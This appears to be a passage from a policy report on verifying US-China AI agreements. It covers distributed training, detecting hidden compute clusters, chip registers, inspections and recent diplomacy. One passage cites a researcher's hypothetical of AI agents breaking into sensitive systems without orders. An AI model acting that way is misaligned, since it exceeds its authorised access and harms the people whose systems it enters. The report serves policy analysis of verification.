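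That seems too fast for the stated connections. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, and each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others. At 500 Mbps, the downloads would take about ten minutes, and the chips would be computing only two-thirds of the time. The figures would roughly agree if each of a participant's eight chips had its own 500 Mbps limit, for a total of about 4 Gbps per participant. Businesses in many cities can buy such a connection, so the run is still good evidence that dedicated cables are unnecessary at this scale.

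The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the conventional way and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2, but did worse on several other tests. Meta used almost twice as much text, but the Covenant team had newer data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Not all such runs succeed. A version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the startup Nous Research, scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

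Google's experiments are more informative about quality because they compare the two methods directly. With eight groups of chips, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Douillard reports average scores of 64.1 and 64.4 percent for one such comparison. Douillard also reports a simulation in which the bandwidth needed by eight data centers falls from 198 to 0.84 Gbps. Google tested its own method, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at the size of the largest models.

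The largest training runs in single data centers use far more computation than Covenant-72B. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, or about a thousand times as many. The largest runs since then have probably used even more.

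### What gets harder with more sites?

Memory sets a minimum size for each site, because DiLoCo requires a full copy of the model at each one. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the model and the optimizer's records. For 72 billion parameters that is 1.15 terabytes (TB), which just fits on eight B200s, though the Covenant software still had to move some data off the chips between computing and communicating. The largest models therefore do not fit on a single server, but a container with 830 H100s has about 66 TB, enough for a model with 2 trillion parameters.

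Some developers avoid the limit by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The machines must then constantly pass intermediate results to one another. Epoch AI notes that this becomes relatively easier for larger models, because computation grows with the square of a model's width while communication grows only in proportion to the width. The startup Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, compressing the intermediate results by up to 100 times.

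Signal delays between sites matter less than time spent waiting for the slowest site. In one of Google's tests, eight groups of chips ran at different speeds. Making every group wait for all the others wasted 16 percent of the capacity. Accepting an update from whichever group was ready avoided that loss, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short waiting period, which let more groups contribute to each update, brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving chips idle.

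Training in separate groups makes chip failures less disruptive. In ordinary training, a broken chip can stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. In the simulation, a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips used 58 percent of its capacity for useful work. Eight independent groups used 88 percent, because the others kept training when one stopped. The simulation covers hardware failures, but dispersed sites would also have power cuts and broken cables, with fewer technicians at each site to fix them.

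The most serious technical doubt is whether training stays efficient across many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a while, and averaging the copies recovers only part of what they learned. Citing experiments by another group, Epoch AI says that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one site to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need six times as much as one. Google's results with eight groups suggest a much smaller loss, and *SPICE* (2026) reports that sending smaller updates to more of the other participants limits the decline as the number of participants grows.

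Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade. The compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant's, had about one three-hundredth of the computing speed of a leading data center. Based on the size of a volunteer protein-simulation project and the money invested in bitcoin mining, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough to sustain the current growth rate for three to six years.

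This forecast is about small companies and volunteers who have to attract other people's chips. A state that already owned 100,000 chips would have only the technical problems to solve, and Epoch AI is optimistic about those.

### Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each

Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. If an agreement banned such runs, they expect violators would use many dispersed sites, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

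Suppose a project has 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and dispersal raises the compute it needs by 30 percent. If the chips reach 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI assumes for large data centers, all 100,000 would perform about 6 × 10^19 operations a second. In one building, they could perform as much computation as Grok 4's training run in about 96 days. Spread across the 20 sites, they would take 125 days. To finish in 96 days, the project would need six more sites. The 30,000 additional chips would cost $900 million at $30,000 each, a large sum but one that a determined government could pay.

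The 30 percent penalty is only an illustration. On Epoch AI's trend, 20 sites would need about 80 percent more compute, and the run would take about 173 days. If Google's results held for 20 sites, the penalty would be close to zero. Both estimates come from much smaller models. A run of this size would suit a model with about 2 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as in Google's largest direct comparison. Even an 80 percent penalty would delay the project by less than three months, so inefficiency alone would probably not deter the developer.

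Commercial fiber lines would also be fast enough to connect the sites. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, each site has to send 1 TB about every 17 minutes, or 8 Gbps on average. Exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step would take 3,200 Gbps. Many commercial buildings can get a 10 Gbps line, and one line per site would be enough if the sites kept training during the exchange, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Each site would also have about 400 TB of memory on its chips, more than ten times what the model needs.

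The example leaves out the work of running such a project. Engineers would have to keep 20 sites on the same software and find faults they could not reproduce elsewhere. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses whenever they can get the power, partly because of this complexity. A covert project would have a stronger reason to accept that complexity.

### Uses that need less communication

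Running a finished model, known as inference, is much easier to disperse than training. Each site needs a copy of the model and can answer requests without exchanging data with the others. If 5,000 chips at a site each produced 1,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes per token, the site would send only 0.16 Gbps. For verification, Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector limit the connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips to a speed fast enough for text but too slow for training gradients. This requires physical access to the chips, so it would not help with sites that inspectors have not found.

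Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the initial training to improve a model's reasoning, falls in between. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes much of the compute and needs no exchange of gradients. The sites that do it can also use a version of the model that is a few updates old instead of waiting for the latest one.

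Prime Intellect used many sites to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part, and that the machines that wrote attempts at tasks used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the parameters. About 80 percent of the computing could therefore happen at sites that only received new versions of the model and sent back text. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, the company used a centralized cluster. Epoch AI sees that run as preparation for larger decentralized ones, but the choice of a centralized cluster also suggests that developers still find a single location easier when they can get one.

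The share of a covert project's work that is hard to disperse may therefore be shrinking. The project could adjust the model's parameters at a few well-connected sites and generate text at many smaller ones.

### Smaller sites, more look-alikes

Splitting training across sites is much easier when the sites are fixed than when they move. A workshop or a parked container can have a fiber line, but a truck on the road has to use a radio or satellite link. At an upload speed of 20 Mbps, sending the 1 TB update from the 20-site example would take more than four and a half days. Even with Covenant-72B's stronger compression, it would take about six hours, while the other sites would be exchanging updates every 17 minutes. A trailer could stop training while it moved, since Google's system lets a group of chips drop out and rejoin later. But it would need both fiber and a megawatt of power at every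 stop, which limits where it can go.

Dispersal shrinks the sites that an observer has to find. A single site with 100,000 H100s needs about 120 MW and is one of the few places that analysts can list and check one by one. Each of the 20 smaller sites needs only 6 MW, and the project could even use 120 containers, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

As the sites get smaller, more innocent places fit their description. In late 2025, Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100e of AI computing worldwide. If a tenth of that were in clusters of 5,000, there would be more than 300 lawful clusters the same size as the 20 secret ones, plus other buildings that look similar from above. Even an analyst who could recognize every AI cluster could not see which ones were training a model together, because they are physically connected only by fiber cable, which is usually underground and of the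 kind that serves any office.

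## Would a hidden AI project be detected, and what must be added to imagery?

No government has yet had to search for a secret AI cluster under an international agreement, so published estimates of the odds of finding one are based on judgment, not on a track record. The estimates differ mainly because of different assumptions about how much computing a state would hide and what searchers could use besides satellites.

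### Chips or data centers?

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging promising, but they mostly have large sites in mind. They think governments could plausibly use satellites, power data and customs records to detect large-scale AI infrastructure without anyone's permission. But they concede that a state could disguise a data center as another kind of energy-hungry facility or divide the computing among smaller sites. Remote sensing is one of ten methods they list, and they rely on each to cover some of the others' gaps.

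Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centers. They argue that secret data centers may be hard to find, and that distributed training will let many data centers function as one. They add that chips are more directly tied than buildings to the activity an agreement would restrict.

Wasil and colleagues also propose tracking the location of chips and inspecting the factories that make them, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The remaining dispute is over which method to rely on most, and that depends on the size of the sites. A project that puts 200 MW in one place has to build something that satellites can watch for months. If it puts the same hardware into 35 existing workshops, images are unlikely to single them out, and a gap in the chip records may be the first sign of the project.

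However, chip tracking needs more cooperation than satellite monitoring. The United States can order Nvidia to record its customers, but it can't send auditors into a Chinese chip factory without China's consent. Satellite monitoring needs no consent and can start at once, whereas millions of chips now in use left the factory before there was a system to track them.

The word "mobile" causes some confusion in this debate because it covers both AI-enabled devices and transportable data centers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes workable approaches to verifying AI agreements, but warns that detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political challenges. A drone that selects its own targets, for example, carries one or a few small chips and runs a model trained elsewhere. An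 inspector would have to open up the weapon to check it, and few armies would allow that. A trailer with a megawatt of AI chips, by contrast, needs the same scarce chips as a data center, so an agreement on data centers could cover it.

### How much could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to quantify a covert AI project. In July 2026 it published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to limit AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

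Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes how two countries that distrust each other would check compliance. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nearly all the chips would then move to licensed data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. He reports that the group expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander is not a neutral reviewer, because he wrote some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants for developing the monitoring technology.

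The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming China began a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. The 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing, so Alexander's untraced 1.5 percent is slightly above the top. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e. In the branch of the story that follows a covert project, China has only about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

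The table converts these amounts into power and buildings at an assumed ratio of 2,290 H100e per megawatt, which Epoch AI forecasts for Google's Omaha site in 2028.

| Hidden computing | Share of 200 million H100e | IT power | Halls of 6 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e (the scenario's branch) | 0.25% | 218 MW | 36 |
| 1.5 million H100e (median estimate) | 0.75% | 655 MW | 109 |
| 3 million H100e (Alexander's 1.5 percent) | 1.5% | 1,310 MW | 218 |

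Any of these projects would be a large data center if it were built in one place, but it could be split into 6 MW halls, which Scher and Thiergart consider too small to be noticeable.

One of the scenario's authors wrote in an online discussion that a project of 500,000 H100e would very likely be detected, but that the team was not sure. The team was more confident that by 2040 each country could rule out a covert project by the other, but that confidence depends on future technology, including working lie detectors and ways to audit AI without exposing its secrets. The team also said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more research could improve the analysis considerably. The judgment that detection is very likely therefore deserves less weight than the estimate of diverted chips, which includes a range.

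### How much would a missed project matter?

Plan A does not depend on finding every hidden chip. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario are used for AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 H100e would have 1/200 as much computing power for that research. According to Alexander, the group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

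One reader found this baffling because, in the scenario's unrestricted race, superintelligence arrives only about a year after the date the deal takes effect. Both claims can be true if having 200 times less compute makes progress ten or more times slower, which is not an extreme assumption. But the calculation also depends on how fast AI methods improve, because a covert project can copy better algorithms from published research but can't get chips that way. The scenario's governments therefore try to get most of their progress from additional chips and to slow the search for better algorithms.

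In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic argued that researchers would probably find a far more efficient way for AI to learn, and that the plan does too little to stop them. Another participant noted that if both governments had such a method, each could secretly break the deal. Alexander accepts that this kind of agreement can work only for a limited time. He writes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and no agreement could work without trust.

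The damage from a missed site also depends on what the agreement lets everyone else do. In Plan A, the licensed data centers keep growing, so 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage. One of the scenario's authors pointed out that the same chips might bring a real advantage if the world had dismantled its chip industry instead. A stricter agreement would therefore need better detection.

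### The evidence from smuggling

Chips have been much harder to track in practice than the 98.5 percent figure suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing and about 4 percent of the 15.7 million H100e Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. Indictments and press investigations describe the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100e.

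The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. The smugglers had to evade only one government's rules, and the receiving country had little reason to stop them. In the scenario, both governments control the factories and audit the sales. Smuggled chips may also be in ordinary data centers that satellites have already photographed. But the smuggling estimate shows how uncertain chip accounting is today. Its upper and lower limits differ by 1.3 million H100e, more than two and a half times the size of the covert project in the scenario's branch.

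C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia.

### What is a clean search worth?

Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a country runs a hidden project, and a year of searching finds nothing. By the formula for an empty search, their estimate falls only to 8.6 percent if the search had a 15 percent chance of detecting such a project, and to 4.3 percent if it had a 60 percent chance. Nobody has measured these detection probabilities, but 15 percent might describe satellites looking for small, scattered sites, and 60 percent a search that combines satellites with other methods.

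To raise the detection probability from 15 to 60 percent, the other methods together would have to find a little over half of the projects that satellites miss. Suppose power data would reveal 25 percent of hidden projects and chip accounting 37 percent. The chance that all three methods miss a project is then 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.63, or about 40 percent. A combination can therefore be useful even if no single method would find most projects.

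This multiplication is valid only if the methods fail for unrelated reasons. A government that controls its grid company, customs service and chip factories could defeat several methods at once. If four in ten possible projects were hidden from every method, the detection probability could not exceed 60 percent. The most useful additions to imagery are therefore sources that the suspected government cannot influence, such as sales records in another country.

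### Counting chips and checking where they are

Chip accounting would work much like START, which counted missiles from the time they left the factory. Each chp would enter a register when it left the factory, and its owner would report every sale, move and disposal. The number of chips at declared sites should then equal the number made minus the number destroyed. Inspectors would know from a shortfall that hardware was missing before anyone knew where it was, which they cannot learn from satellites.

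A register of AI chips is feasible partly because few companies design or make them. Alexander names Nvidia and Huawei as designers and TSMC, Intel and the Chinese company SMIC as manufacturers. But even a good count could miss a large project, since an error of 1.5 percent in 15.7 million H100e is about 235,000, enough for 47 clusters of 5,000 H100s. Inspectors would also have to watch old chips being destroyed, because an owner could otherwise report working ones as scrap. Chips from a secret factory would never enter the register.

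Investigators would have to reconstruct the sales of chips already in circulation. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports far above what a region's declared data centers need, and having banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. As a precedent, they cite the US Blue Lantern program, in which officials check the buyers of American defense equipment before and after shipment. But customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

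A location check could show whether a registered chip is still roughly where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored on the chip and sends it back. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometers from the server.

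This check doesn't require anyone to enter the building, and it reveals only the chip's general location. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could send a valid reply from another machine. A disconnected chip would not reply at all, so inspectors would have reason to question its owner but would not know where to look for the chip. A radius of 500 kilometers is also far too coarse to distinguish a licensed data center from a workshop in the next town.

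A chip can also be where it should be and still be used for a hidden project, because customers can rent computing over the internet. A satellite would show only a lawful data center. The US government is also concerned about such rentals. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese organizations rent computing power.

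To find such a customer, inspectors would need the data center's customer records or a way to check the work itself. For example, they could rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs on a machine they trust and compare the results. If 5 percent of the records were false, a sample of 100 would miss all of them less than 1 percent of the time. Researchers still have to work out how much this would slow the computers and how to protect trade secrets and users' data. Rerunning jobs would work only at declared sites, but it would give a covert project a reason to avoid them. The project would then need chips that are missing from the register.

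### Power records and informants

Wasil and colleagues propose that governments monitor electricity use with measuring devices on the grid or by obtaining grid data through espionage. They would then estimate how much computing a site does from its energy use. They concede that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

National electricity statistics would be too coarse to reveal a covert project. China uses more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of over 1,100 GW, so a project drawing 218 MW would add only about 0.02 percent. Data from individual substations would be much more useful, since Russian power companies have used local measurements to find cryptocurrency mining farms thousands of times smaller than such a project. But a foreign government seldom has such data, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

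Informants can reveal what a building is for, which neither power data nor images can do reliably. If 500 people know about a hidden project and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one talks is 39 percent in the first year and 78 percent over three years. Spreading the project over more sites to avoid satellite detection would require more staff, which would increase the risk of a leak.

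In reality, the decisions would not be independent, because strict security would deter everyone at once. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might prevent employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular staff interviews as a partial remedy. They also recommend rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties to people who report financial violations. In 2018, it awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. An engineer on a secret state project would be taking a much greater personal risk than those three did.

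Rewards may also attract people who invent stories, and the informant Curveball showed how much harm one such person can do. But when an informant names a place, analysts can check the claim against imagery. Images of the site Curveball described showed a wall where he had said there was a road for trailers, and disregarding that evidence was a mistake.

### Inspections and displays

Inspectors can open a container and read the labels on the chips, so an inspection can settle questions that years of images might not. But they have to know where to go, get permission to enter, and arrive before the owner can prepare.

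Smugglers have reportedly deceived inspectors who announced their visits. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection put duplicate serial numbers on other servers to replace machines already in China. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list would have found everything in order. Earlier in 2024, the same outlet interviewed members of eight networks that smuggled H100s, and they showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $30,000 per chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 H100s, two-thirds of a 5,000-chip cluster.

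Shorter notice would make this kind of deception harder, but it would not stop an owner from moving genuine chips after the inspectors leave. An inspection shows only that the chips were there on that day. Confirming that they stay there would require tamper-evident seals, location checks or repeat visits. Images could help by showing trucks at the loading dock soon after a visit, but not what the trucks carried.

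A cooperative display, like those under START, would bring the equipment into view. A state might agree to open suspicious containers while a satellite passes overhead, or to switch off a data center for an hour so that a thermal satellite can record it cooling. Opening containers would be only a small burden on an innocent owner. Some innocent owners would still refuse, to protect commercial or military secrets, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of a violation. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that states commit, as they did under START, to exchange data and not to interfere with satellites.

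A display reveals only what the owner chooses to show. If a state opens 50 containers, observers learn nothing about a fifty-first in another province unless they know how many there should be. Displays are therefore most useful alongside a register of chips, which provides that number.

### When is suspicion enough to act?

The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections, according to Wasil and colleagues. A body that monitored AI could also use them to decide where to look.

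How much suspicion justifies a response depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Let r be the harm from acting against an innocent site divided by the harm from leaving a violating one alone. If acting would stop the violation, it is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is greater than r / (1 + r). The values of r in this table are invented.

| Response | r | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|
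| Request an inspection | 1/50 | 2% |
| Accuse the state publicly | 1/4 | 20% |
| Sabotage the site | 9 | 90% |

Suppose analysts think there is a 1 percent chance that a certain workshop contains hidden AI chips. Thermal images then show steady heat throughout a holiday week, a pattern five times as likely at a site with AI chips as at an ordinary workshop. The probability rises to 4.8 percent. This is enough to request an inspection but far too little to support an accusation, since the workshop is still about 20 times as likely not to contain hidden chips as to contain them.

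Suppose also that inspectors find the chips at 95 percent of real sites and mistake lawful equipment for hidden AI chips at 1 percent of innocent ones. If they report chips, suspicion rises to 83 percent. If they find nothing, it falls to 0.3 percent. But if advance warning to the owner meant that inspectors found chips at only half of real sites, finding nothing would lower suspicion only to 2.5 percent, and a second visit would still be justified.

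The values of r are political judgments, and a government that greatly fears a rival's AI will set them lower. Iraq shows how much harm a false accusation can do, and a state that is falsely accused many times may stop admitting inspectors. Missing a violation could be even worse if the hidden project soon produced a dangerous AI. However, the AI Futures Project estimates that a small project would need over a decade to do so, which leaves time to inspect a site before accusing anyone. If better algorithms shortened that to a few months, officials would be under pressure to act on the images alone.

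Some strategists would rely more on threats than on inspectors. Under a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, states would sabotage any rival project that came close to a dangerous lead, and the fear of sabotage would deter states from seeking one. *AI 2040* includes a similar threat to destroy a violator's computing hardware.

Such deterrence fails if rivals cannot observe each other. A state that expects its project to stay hidden has little to fear from the threat of sabotage, and one that mistakes a harmless data center for a dangerous project may attack it and start the conflict the threat was supposed to prevent. Even a complete map of data centers would not be enough, because images show very little about how capable the AI inside has become. A policy of sabotage therefore needs at least as much verification as an agreement does, and it gives states less reason to admit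 inspectors.

### Who can get the images?

Anyone with enough money can buy many of the images, but much of the expert interpretation is private. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the research company SemiAnalysis uses satellite images in a model of data centers that it sells to businesses but does not publish. Epoch AI publishes its estimates, so outsiders can check them. Existing lists of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy, and the Federation regards imagery as an independent source that can make them more credible.

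Governments can also restrict the supply of commercial satellite images. American satellite operators need a federal license, and in March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing through a government portal. An inspection agency that relied only on American companies could lose access to new images in a crisis, and China might not trust the images it did get. China also has commercial imaging satellites, so an agency could buy images of the same site from both countries and compare them. This would make it harder for either government to withhold or alter the evidence.

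### What have the United States and China agreed?

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, cited the White House as saying the talks would begin by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked how the agreement would define an incident and who would answer at each end of the channel.

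The channel could be useful even without a treaty. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gave the example of AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese systems without orders. It is unclear how one government would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. Either government could also use the channel to ask about a suspicious building, although neither has announced such a use.

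President Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

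The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Satellites and chip registers would not help, because whether an officer approved a strike depends on software and procedures inside a military command. This is close to weapons and devices, the area where the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects the greatest political resistance.

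Researchers have proposed rules that would be easier to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* discusses a list of approved AI systems that have passed standard tests, and a list of banned uses such as covert influence campaigns and fraud. It argues that the rules the United States and China negotiate will depend largely on which ones they can verify. Approving each system before anyone uses it, even inside the company that built it, would require inspectors to know where the computing takes place.

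A treaty on that scale does not seem close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." American chip policy is also moving away from the joint control that Plan A requires. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the restrictions of November 16, three days before the presidents met.

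Export controls also give China a reason to keep its chips off any register. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about a third of the country's AI computing came from smugglers, and a complete declaration would expose the companies that bought it. An agreement based on chip accounting would probably have to offer an amnesty for those chips, or it would begin with several hundred thousand H100 equivalents missing from the count.
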